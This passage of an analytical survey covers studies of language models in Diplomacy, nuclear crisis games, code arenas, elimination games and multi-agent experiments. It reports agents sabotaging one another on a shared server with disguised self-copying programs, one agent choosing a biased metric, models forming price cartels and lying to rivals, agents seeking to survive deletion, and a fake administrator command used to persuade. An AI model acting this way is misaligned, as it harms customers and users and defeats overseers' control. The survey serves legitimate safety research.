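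Kimi-K2's conduct also seemed to depend on its opponent. In one game, it threatened Italy, played by Devstral-Small, until Italy gave in to its demands, and later invaded anyway. In another, it played Turkey against o3's Russia and gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city. Russia kept attacking, and when Turkey was about to be eliminated, Kimi-K2 passed Russia information about Italy. Two games can't establish a habit, but in these Kimi-K2 did the opposite of Tit for Tat by attacking a player that had given in to its demands and helping one that kept attacking it.

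### How much the instructions mattered

The wording of the instructions greatly changed how the models played. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times, pushing harder for attack each time, and in the last version they told the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". The share of Mistral-Small's orders that told units to stay put fell from 58.9 per cent with the original instructions to 24.1 per cent with the last version. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three games out of ten with the original instructions and nine with the most aggressive ones.

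That experiment measured moves and victories but not whether the models kept their promises, so it doesn't show whether the aggressive wording also made them less trustworthy. Even the standard instructions told each model to aim for world domination and "expand aggressively". A model that breaks a treaty under those instructions may be doing what it understood its user to want.

Models could also influence each other through their messages. In a separate test, the researchers set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake command from an administrator worked about as often as the best of these methods, but improved relations more than twice as much. Mistral-Small played all the targets, so other models may be harder to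 persuade.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put language models in charge of two rival nuclear powers. With no third country to attack, the players had much less to offer each other than players do in Diplomacy. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one with each model against itself.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two didn't have to match. The models had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only descriptions of these options, but Payne assigned each option a number for his analysis. Nuclear threats and displays began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, and threats of strategic strikes at 850, and full strategic war was 1,000. Occasionally the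 simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had acted knew it was an accident.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude's honesty when the stakes were low was a poor guide to what it would do when they were high. Its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at levels below 200, but between 200 and 500 it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time.

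In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The exception, a game GPT-5.2 played against itself, lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear threats. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Three sides reached full strategic war, one played by Gemini and two by GPT-5.2. Gemini chose it. In his main text, Payne attributes GPT-5.2's two cases to accidents that raised lesser nuclear actions to the maximum, but in some footnotes he writes that the model chose full war itself.

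Deadlines made a large difference to who won. The table gives wins and losses, without the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline, and its opponents took advantage. When there was a deadline, it escalated sharply near the end, often against opponents that had learned to expect restraint. OpenAI's earlier models had also cooperated to their own detriment in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments that Payne ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 cautious and that it abandoned this caution when it faced certain defeat, but he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

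### Problems with the crisis design

Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came as part of particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. The sample is also small. Each model took a side 14 times, so the 7 per cent rate at which Gemini reached strategic war represents a single case.

The rules and roles also favored escalation. Every game had a winner, and a nuclear strike could win it. A side that was losing as the deadline approached had little reason to hold back, because the game included nothing after the deadline that a war could destroy. Some players read in their scenarios that their opportunity might not come again, and the models repeated this phrase when they explained their attacks.

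The role descriptions make the models' "personalities" harder to judge. Payne calls Gemini "the Madman" because it described unpredictability as a useful tool. But the simulation had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Claude wrote much the same thing when it played that leader. Giving every model a neutral role would help separate its own tendencies from the part it was playing.

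Payne compared the models with theories of human strategy but had no people play the same game. He cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' behavior in that study also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to arms control, where two rivals can both gain from an agreement, as Austria and Italy can in Diplomacy.

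## Tournaments between language models: code arenas and elimination games

Researchers used Diplomacy and simulated nuclear crises mainly to study how language models behave, but other contests are mainly meant to rank the models. An ordinary benchmark asks every model the same questions, and it stops being useful once models answer nearly all of them correctly or have seen the answers in training. A contest against an opponent that adapts has no fixed set of correct answers. In some tournaments the models write programs that fight for them, and in others they play directly, by talking, voting or shooting.

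### Programs that models rewrite between rounds

In *CodeClash*, two language models each maintain a codebase (a folder of program files) for 15 rounds. At the start of a round, each model gets up to 30 turns to read, edit and test its files. The two programs then play each other, often hundreds of times, and the one that wins more matches wins the round. The arena copies the match logs into both folders. Neither model has access to the other's code, and neither keeps any memory of earlier rounds except what it wrote in its own files.

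Core War is one of the six arenas. In the others, programs steer snakes around a grid (BattleSnake), gather resources and territory (Halite), play poker, fight tank duels (RoboCode) or command a team of robots (RobotRumble). The researchers tested eight models and had every pair play ten tournaments in each arena, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. The table gives the Elo ratings overall and in two of the arenas.

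| Model | Overall | Core War | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1248 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1599 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 926 | 1429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 978 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 1170 | 886 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 929 | 945 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 29 points overall, which predicts that it would win about 54 per cent of their tournaments. The order changes a lot from arena to arena. Sonnet 4.5 is far ahead in Core War but fourth in poker, where GPT-5 mini, the weakest at Core War, comes second.

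Beating other models didn't make a program good by human standards. Sonnet 4.5 played against gigachad, the highest-ranked RobotRumble program with public code. Gigachad stayed the same throughout the tournaments, while Sonnet could revise its program after every round. Sonnet lost all 150 rounds, and its programs won none of the 37,500 matches in them. The test covered only one model, one opponent and one arena.

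The researchers also built ladders of human-written programs, 58 for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, which a model climbs by beating one after another. On the Core War ladder, GPT-5 mini's best score was 260, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 233 and Sonnet 4.5's was 205, but it is unclear whether a higher score is better. The paper ranks the programs from weakest to strongest, so GPT-5 mini would have beaten nearly all of them, although it came last in Core War against other models. If the scores instead count places from the top, GPT-5 mini beat only the few weakest programs and Sonnet 4.5 got furthest. That reading fits the models' Core War ratings better, but the paper treats a higher score as an improvement when it compares two sets of editing tools.

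### Did the models learn from their losses?

Most models made little use of the logs, which recorded how each match was won or lost. The researchers had GPT-5 read the record of each editing session and judge whether anything in it, such as a log or test result, justified the model's changes. GPT-5 found no such basis in more than 65 per cent of rounds for every model except the two Claude Sonnets. Models often claimed to know why they had lost after reading only the first lines of a log, which didn't reach the decisive moment. Sonnet 4.5 made such unsupported claims in 17 per cent of rounds overall and 46 per cent of BattleSnake rounds. It tested its changes in 56 per cent of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about one in five. Three of the researchers checked 100 sessions by hand, and their majority view matched GPT-5's on about nine judgments in ten.

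It's less clear how much careful analysis would have helped. In almost 80 per cent of rounds, o3 made changes without a basis for them, yet it finished third, close behind the leaders. Another experiment gave three models their opponent's code from the previous round of Core War. Sonnet 4.5 looked at the code in 99 per cent of rounds and won slightly less often than before. GPT-5 looked in 13 per cent, and its share of rounds won rose from 66.8 to 74.6 per cent.

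Models also rarely recovered from a defeat. Sonnet 4.5 won 71 per cent of its rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. The researchers take this as a sign that models can't rethink a failed strategy. Part of the drop would occur anyway, because a model that has just lost is probably facing one of its stronger opponents. Suppose a model meets two opponents equally often and wins 95 per cent of rounds against one and 45 per cent against the other. It wins 70 per cent overall but only 49 per cent of the rounds that follow a loss, even if it never gets better or worse.

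Red Queen dynamics can hide a model's progress when its rival is improving too. *LLM Skirmish*, another contest in which models write game scripts, avoids this by having the scripts from all rounds play each other afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5's scripts from round 5 had an average win rate 20 per cent higher than its scripts from round 1. GLM 4.7 gained 16 per cent, GPT-5.2 gained 7 and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 6, while Gemini 3 Pro, the fifth model, did not improve. Most of these models are newer than those in *CodeClash*, so they may be better at using feedback, but the games and measures differ too much to be sure.

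### How the code changed

For each model and opponent, the researchers compared the ten BattleSnake programs the model had written by a given round. The programs grew less alike as the tournaments went on. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the similarity of GPT-5's programs fell from about 0.41 in round 1 to 0.16 in round 15. The researchers call this creativity. It could also be drift, since many small edits will make any two texts diverge. Code can also stay varied while performance becomes more alike, as happened with the warriors in Digital Red Queen.

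The folders also filled with clutter. Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament on average and never touched 18 of them after the round in which it made them. One of its BattleSnake folders ended up with 13 analysis scripts, most of which did the same job on a different log. o3 created fewer than five files per tournament and usually changed about 51 lines of code per round, compared with more than 400 for the Claude models. None of these habits correlated with winning. Fifteen rounds may be too few for a messy codebase to become a handicap, as it would in software that people maintain for years.

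### An elimination game with a jury

A model that plays through a program can't persuade anyone. In the game that Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, modelled on the television show *Survivor*, persuasion is nearly all there is. Seven language models play under anonymous labels. Each of the first five rounds has the same steps:

1. Each player picks another for a private talk.
2. Every player makes a speech to the whole group about why it should stay.
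3. The players vote in private, and the one with the most votes is out.
4. All the players, including those already out, update their notes on the game.

The last two players then make a final speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner.

The jury changes the value of betrayal. In Diplomacy, betrayal is safest when the ally will be too weak to strike back. In the elimination game, a player who votes out an ally gives that ally a vote in the final. Votes are private, though, so the ally may not know who betrayed it.

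In one published game, several players made pacts not to vote for each other. In the third round, a player labelled QSZX pointed out that two others, XTFR and PXBB, had attacked the same fault in nearly the same words, and accused them of secretly working together. The two had discussed the fault, as PXBB's speech mentioned. Both voted against QSZX for being preoccupied with alliances, a third player joined them, and QSZX was eliminated. In the fifth round, XTFR voted out its partner ZJLW, then told the jury that this proved it put its principles above its friendships. PXBB won the game.

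### What a skill of 5.64 means

Elo compares two players at a time, so Murphy ranks the models with the Plackett–Luce model, which handles larger groups. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) explains that it generalizes the Bradley–Terry model, on which Elo is based. Each model i has a skill λᵢ, and its chance of winning a game is its share of all the skill at the table:

P(i wins) = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ, summed over the seven players

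GPT-5.5 came first with an estimated skill of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex with 2.86. Only the ratios between skills affect the predicted win rates. Against six players with a skill of 1 each, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64/11.64, or 48 per cent, of games. Its lead over GPT-5.2 is equivalent to about 104 Elo points.

The estimates start by assuming that every model has an average skill of 1, then adjust this using the results of 999 games among 49 models. Wins count for more and losses for less against stronger opponents. Finishing second earns nothing, so each game provides little information and the estimates stay uncertain. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, and the 95 per cent interval for its skill is 3.73 to 7.97. This overlaps with GPT-5.2's interval of 2.07 to 4.57, but the estimated probability that GPT-5.5 is the stronger player is still 99.8 per cent. The probability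 that the second-placed model is stronger than the third is only about 66 per cent.

The starting assumption can matter a lot for models with few games. GPT-5.4 Pro lost its only game, but its estimated skill of 0.89 ranks it 20th, ahead of 29 models, most of which had won games. The interval for that estimate runs from 0.02 to 3.35, so the ranking is almost meaningless for this model.

### Jurors who prefer their own developer's models

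Murphy also used the game records to test whether jurors favor finalists from their own developer. He used only games whose two finalists came from different developers, and adjusted for some developers' models being more popular with all jurors. Jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer, with an interval of 4.7 to 11.8.

The preference was strongest among OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. It was 10.4 points among Google's, 7.5 among xAI's and 3.7 among Anthropic's, but there were too few votes to rule out chance for any of these three.

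The labels hid which model was which, so jurors could only have judged the finalists by how they wrote or argued. Two models with similar training may find the same kind of speech convincing, so the votes needn't involve any loyalty or agreement between them. Having a single model rewrite all the final speeches in one neutral style would help separate these possibilities, since a preference for familiar wording should then disappear.

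The finding weakens the ranking, as Murphy acknowledges. The Plackett–Luce formula assumes that the ratio between two players' chances stays the same whoever else is playing, which can't be right if a sympathetic juror helps one of them. OpenAI made 11 of the 49 models, including the top four. The effect on the final vote is probably modest. With two OpenAI jurors out of five, a 15.7-point preference adds about 0.3 of a vote on average, which is enough to swing some close finals but not to explain why GPT-5.5 won 45 per cent of its games when an average player would win 14 per cent. The preference could also affect the five elimination votes, which the analysis did not cover.

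### Chess, Werewolf and poker

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science contests, run a public set of tournaments called Game Arena. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, it began with chess, where both players see the whole board, and then added two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em poker and Werewolf, which both involve hidden information. Werewolf is a party game in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and the rest try to identify them by discussion and vote.

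In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf. Google says they detected when a player's public claims didn't match its votes. Since Google makes both models and helps run the contest, an independent analysis of the game records would be useful. Unlike the elimination game, Werewolf has teams with a shared goal, so it tests coordination as well as deception.

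### What thirty games can settle

*A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, June 2026) describes a battle royale among 11 language models. The models moved around a two-dimensional map with guns, grenades and cars while a shrinking safe zone pushed them together. Liang works for OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. He ran 30 games and left out the most expensive models to keep the cost down.

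| Model | Wins | Kills | Average score | Deaths outside the safe zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13 | 30 | 13.1 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 38 | 12.2 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 26 | 9.0 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 22 | 7.3 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 16 | 4.8 | 3 |

Grok won 13 games, far more than the two or three an average player would win, so luck alone is unlikely to explain its record. But its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 63 per cent. Its lead over Sonnet is also uncertain, because if the two were equally likely to win, one of them would still take at least 13 of their 18 combined wins about 10 per cent of the time.

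Win counts are very weak evidence of differences in skill among the lower-ranked models. Three models never won, but a model with an average chance of winning, one in 11, would go 30 games without a win about 6 per cent of the time, and a model with a one-in-20 chance would do so 21 per cent of the time. Chance could also easily produce the differences between models with one, two and three wins.

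The games also weren't independent, because each model kept two files of notes that it could rewrite after every match and read in the next. Grok discovered within a few matches that it could kill opponents by ramming them with a car, wrote this in its notes and kept doing it. Its later victories may all come from that one discovery. Liang would have to rerun the whole series several times, starting with empty notes each time, to find out whether Grok is good at this game or made one lucky discovery.

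The ranking also depends on the scoring system. A win was worth 10 points, second place 7 and each kill 5. GPT-5.4 finished second under this system with two wins, but would have ranked first on kills alone and tied for fourth on wins alone.

Liang attributes the result to an "alignment tax", the performance a model loses because its developer trained it to be careful and helpful. Sonnet kept proposing truces and telling others where it was, usually without getting a reply, while Grok attacked. Liang doesn't conclude that Grok is the better model, and says he would rather have Claude in a house with children.

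Sonnet did offer truces, and in a game with one winner the offers may well have lost it points. But that explanation isn't well tested. Liang cites Sonnet's eight deaths outside the safe zone as a sign of hesitation, but Grok had 15. Sonnet also won more games than every other model except Grok, including several models that offered no truces. A rerun without cars would show how much of Grok's lead came from its willingness to attack and how much from a single trick with cars.

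### What fresh opponents can rule out

These contests make it harder to rely on memorization. A model can't look up the right vote in a game that has never happened, or the program that beats an opponent's latest revision. But it can still use remembered tactics. Fans have written a great deal about how to win *Survivor*, and good methods for steering a snake through a grid are public, as is the code of hundreds of Core War warriors. When Dharna and colleagues' model wrote a good pursuer without any feedback, it was probably relying on such material.

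A tournament also has no maximum score, unlike a fixed test, because a new model can always beat the current leader. The one exception Murphy notes is that models might stop improving and just trade wins. Relative scores hide changes that affect the whole field, unless old models or human-written programs stay in the contest. The matches against gigachad showed how much the Elo ratings alone had left out.

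Models can rank differently in the same game when their opponents change. Among only Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 won the largest share of Core War rounds, although Sonnet's Core War rating against all eight models was 442 points higher than GPT-5's. *CodeClash* found that the overall ranking stayed similar in six-player Core War, but the winner changed between consecutive rounds 48 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent in two-player games.

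### Tactics and roles

The rewritten Diplomacy prompts showed that instructions can affect play as much as opponents do, and the story around the rules can too. In *Game 8df236fb*, five models discuss and then vote in private, much as in the elimination game. The models read in their prompt that only one will survive and that the others "will be deprecated and shut down". A model that pleads for its life there may value its own continuation, or may be playing the character described in the prompt. In Murphy's game the loser is only eliminated, but he warns that even then, models with no real stake in the result may not behave as they would when something depends on it.

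The startup Emergence has drawn much larger conclusions from simulated societies. Its first simulation, Emergence World, appeared in May 2026. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026), its agents could interact for weeks with access to live news and weather, and some went on crime sprees. The company's researchers said the agents turned to crime because they had had time to develop distinct personalities.

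A second version followed in September. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that Emergence ran seven identical worlds for 16 days, each with different models, and disturbed them with events such as phishing attacks and false information. The company says that agents accepted false claims without checking them, voted to "kill" another agent and tried to hide what they were doing. It also says that they looked for ways to survive deletion when they believed people might end the experiment.

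Emergence is making these claims about its own product, and its experiment doesn't fully support the headlines. Agents in one world influence each other, so a crime wave that spreads among them is closer to one observation than to dozens. The seven worlds ran different models, so a difference between two worlds could come from the models or from one chance event early on. To show that time and personality caused the crimes, Emergence would also need to compare long runs with short ones, and agents that keep their memories with agents that don't.

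The records of the vote to kill an agent can show that the other agents received a false report, didn't verify it and voted to remove the agent it accused. This failure to check information could happen in any group of agents that decides by vote. "Killing" is the simulation's word for the removal. A model that votes to kill a character in a simulated town may be continuing a kind of story that is common in its training data, so the vote doesn't show that it would delete a working program.

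The separation is harder in the battle royale because the models wrote their own roles. One of the two note files described the model's persona, and the game added it to every prompt in the next match. Grok called itself ZoneReaper and GPT-5.4 called itself QuietVector. Grok's boasts are therefore partly a response to text it had written earlier. Its car-ramming is better evidence of a tactic, because the game recorded the kills and ramming worked regardless of its persona.

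Researchers can test for role-play by changing the story and the incentives separately. They could run the same vote twice with the same consequences, describing removal as killing in one run and as dropping a name from a list in the other. If the agents vote differently, the wording matters. Researchers could then keep the wording fixed and penalize agents that vote for removal. Agents that respond to incentives should vote for removal less often, while agents following the story may vote as before.

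Behavior that comes from playing a role can still do harm if the agent has access to real systems. If a tactic appears only when the instructions tell a story about survival, a company can avoid it by leaving that story out of the instructions it gives its agents. But if the tactic appears whenever it gives the agent an advantage, rewording the instructions may not be enough, and the company would have to change the incentives or limit what the agents can do.

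## A shared server and a shared market: language-model agents with conflicting aims

The models in the battle royale and the elimination game were told in their instructions that they were in a contest. Agents in ordinary use get a task, such as rewriting a piece of software, that may conflict with another agent's. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had seen such conflicts in real use and built an experiment around them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes that experiment, along with tests of pricing and teamwork.

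### Three agents and one backend

In each episode, three copies of one Claude model worked on separate virtual machines (simulated computers). All three could also reach a fourth machine running a Python backend, the part of a program that runs on a server and handles users' requests. Anthropic told each agent to move the backend to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

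With only one backend, the agents couldn't all succeed. Agents of every model tested soon treated the interference as deliberate and began sabotaging the others while protecting their own work. They disabled each other's accounts and repeatedly shut down each other's processes. They also disguised hostile programs, some of which copied themselves, as routine system tools or as another agent's work.

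An agent that found its work undone could instead have asked who else was using the server. Anthropic says Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 behaved worst because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson points to overeagerness. He expects it to become a bigger problem as developers train models harder on completing tasks.

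Some agents hesitated before using force. One running Mythos Preview noted that it could take away the others' access, but called this very aggressive and potentially harmful to "real colleagues". It then weighed that harm against an endless fight that would make the server unusable.

### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
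- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to take part any longer.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, by standing down or by some other means.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

The models differed greatly:

| Model | How its episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not settled, with dozens of episodes unresolved |
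| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, sometimes by force first and then by truce |
| Mythos 5 | By truce in 98 per cent of episodes, sometimes after an earlier lockout |

Many of the truces began with a message in a text file or in the note attached to a code change. The agents explained their conflicting instructions, apologized, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity while it had itself "behaved badly". The apologies could be imitations of how people write after a quarrel, but removing the hostile code changed the server.

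A truce was possible because the agents' interests didn't conflict completely. If three agents are equally good at sabotage, each has about a one-in-three chance of winning a fight. Drawing lots would give each the same chance without the risk of wrecking the server.

The 98 per cent figure comes from about 118 of 120 episodes, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But it reflects only how the episodes ended, so the truces include some in which a Mythos 5 agent first locked the others out and later reversed this. Anthropic found that Mythos models often locked out their rivals before reaching a better solution. It concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily cooperate better, and can use force sooner.

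The experiment can't show how often such conflicts happen in practice, because Anthropic made the goals incompatible on purpose. Every episode also used three copies of the same model, which may accept the same compromise. Murphy's jurors favored finalists from their own developer, and a similar preference could make truces easier between copies of Mythos 5 than between agents from rival companies. Running models from different developers on the same server would test this.

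### A contest with a chosen yardstick

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the dispute with a tournament. They would compare how well the application performed in each language, and the winner would keep the backend.

The agent assigned to Rust saw that the choice of test could decide the winner. It looked for a measure that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favor Rust, and described its proposal as self-serving but "genuinely principled". In its reasoning, it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the contest, lost, and let the Rust agent take over the codebase.

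The tournament stopped the sabotage, but it had two faults. First, the agents chose the criterion without consulting the users. Some companies may care less about how fast a backend runs than about whether their staff can maintain the code. Second, the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions under a bargain the users had never approved. An agent that asks a human to decide avoids both faults, although the work has to wait for an answer.

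The Rust agent's proposal could have been biased even if every detail in it was honest, much as Cicero could hide a hostile plan in Diplomacy without saying anything false. The other agents could have protected themselves by proposing measures of their own, or by agreeing on several measures before anyone ran a test.

### Compared with Core War

The sabotage resembled Core War in several ways, but the agents' situation was different:

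| | Core War | The server conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Setting** | One block of simulated memory | One shared server, with a separate machine for each agent |
| **Knowledge of rivals** | A warrior knows that it has an opponent but not where | The agents don't know at first that there are others |
| **Self-copying** | Replicators such as MICE | Some of the hostile programs |
| **Disguise** | Decoys and hidden code | Programs posing as system tools or as a rival's work |
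| **Source of the tactics** | People write them before the battle | The models devise them during the episode |
| **Purpose** | Destroying the opponent | Moving a backend to another language |
| **Ways to stop** | None except a win or a draw | Messages, standing down or asking a human |

Self-copying and disguise therefore appeared even though no one had asked the agents to fight. Both are useful to any program that another program is trying to remove. The models may have learned them from their training text, where computer security is a common subject.

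Both warriors in Core War follow the same rules, and neither can change them. But on the server, an agent with administrator rights could decide what the others were allowed to do. The first agent to use those rights could end the conflict at once, so waiting was risky. The server's owner could remove that danger by giving each agent access only to its own files and accounts, although the agents would still disagree about the language.

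### Who pays for a price floor

A truce between competing sellers can harm people who have no part in it. Anthropic tested this with a Bertrand pricing game, in which several sellers offer the same product and customers look for the lowest price. Runs had between three and eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximize its own profit.

Suppose three sellers each pay $10 per item, and customers buy 200 − 10P items when the lowest price is P dollars. The customers' benefit is the most they would have paid for each item minus what they did pay, added up over all the items sold.

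| Price | Items sold | Sellers' total profit | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | $0 | $500 |
| $15 | 50 | $250 | $125 |

Raising the price from $10 to $15 costs the customers $375. The sellers gain $250 of that, and the other $125 is lost because 50 items that customers valued at more than $10 go unsold.

Each seller has a reason to break an agreement to charge $15. If all three keep it, they earn about $83 each. A seller that charges $14.99 while the others stay at $15 takes every customer and earns almost the whole $250. If the others then cut their prices too, the price falls toward $10. The sellers therefore face a social dilemma, but their cooperation is collusion because it makes customers pay more.

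Repeated play can hold the agreement together. Suppose one price cut ends it for good, after which nobody makes a profit. A seller that cuts its price gets $250 once, and one that keeps to the agreement gets $250/n in every round, where n is the number of sellers. With w as the weight of the next round, as in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, keeping the agreement is at least as good when

(250/n) / (1 − w) ≥ 250, or w ≥ 1 − 1/n

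The minimum value of w rises from 2/3 with three sellers to 7/8 with eight, because with more sellers, each gets a smaller share of the profit and is more tempted to take all of it.

When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they colluded. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

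Anthropic then removed all direct communication between the agents. They could still see a public board of listings, and they matched each other's prices to the penny. Matching can support a high price much as Tit for Tat supports cooperation, because a seller gains little from cutting its price if its rivals respond immediately. Matching also leaves no written agreement for an investigator to find.

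But equal prices alone don't prove collusion. Sellers of identical goods would also charge the same price if competition had driven them all down to $10. The better measure is how far the price stays above cost, but Anthropic gives no figures for this in the runs without communication. Identical models might also arrive at the same price because they reason alike.

### The vending-machine cartel

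Agents running on different models formed a cartel in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI company Andon Labs in which agents run competing vending machines at the same location. Their collusion therefore can't be explained by the models being identical. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed there against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5, as Inc. reports. Opus 4.6 organized its rivals into a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. According to Tangermann, in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

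Opus 4.6 also acted against the rivals it was fixing prices with. It directed them to expensive suppliers, then denied having done so months later in simulated time. When competitors ran short of stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

In a later experiment, Andon Labs put GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in competition. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), all three paid $1.50 for a bottled drink, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

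Suppose customers buy 300 bottles and always choose the cheapest machine. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes $65. If Sol cuts its price by a penny to $2.14, it sells all 300 and makes $192, while its rivals make nothing until they respond. The customers save $3 in total and still pay $192 more than the bottles cost wholesale. The agreement made Sol's price cut more profitable by keeping the other two sellers' prices high.

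Opus 5 broke more agreements than Sol did. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives Andon Labs' count across all runs as 11 broken truces for Opus 5, two for GPT and one for Kimi. These counts don't account for how many agreements each model made, and a model that makes more has more to break. Opus 5 also noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. Ignorance of the law therefore doesn't explain those proposals, though Opus 5 may have treated the law as part of a fictional setting.

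### Training or incentives?

According to Anderson, Anthropic traced the lying, cartels and threats in Vending-Bench Arena to two kinds of training, one specific to business tasks and one meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents. Anderson writes that the behavior disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs, which developed the simulation, found a smaller change. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models. It also made less money. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

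Training may therefore account for much of the deception but only part of the price-fixing. A seller that wants as much money as possible has a reason to propose a price floor whether or not its training made it ruthless. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is also uncertain, because a gap at least this large would occur about 10 per cent of the time if both models were equally likely to form cartels.

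Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. But even after adjusting for this difference in volume, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 sent emails about coordination at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate.

Andon Labs has worked with Anthropic on other projects, and both designed the tests they report on. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, also examines agents that compete for computing resources or market share, and describes group failures that can't be reduced to failures of individual agents.

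### Agents that make the same choice

Two copies of one model with similar instructions and information often act alike, even when they have many options. Anthropic calls such agents "low variance". In an early version of a software project, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. Agents in several runs of a writing workshop titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems.

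This matters more when the shared choice is a bad one. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10 per cent chance of making a serious mistake. On average, one agent makes it, whether or not their choices are connected. But all ten fail together one time in ten if they always choose alike, and only once in ten billion if they choose independently. Anderson therefore recommends that developers monitor agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

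In an iterated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at once, which greatly reduced their rewards. Their similarity could have helped them, as it helps Tennenholtz's programs, which cooperate when their source code matches. But each agent apparently chose as if its defection would not affect what the others did.

Another experiment produced the same kind of collective failure in a job queue. The agents shared a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. To get their jobs accepted, they set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent may get ahead by sending requests more often than the others, but once they all do it, none has an advantage and the requests clog the system.

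Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says the forum's success would depend on the model and its instructions. Limiting how often each agent can make requests would be simpler and would work even if the agents never learned to cooperate.

### Agreement without sharing what they know

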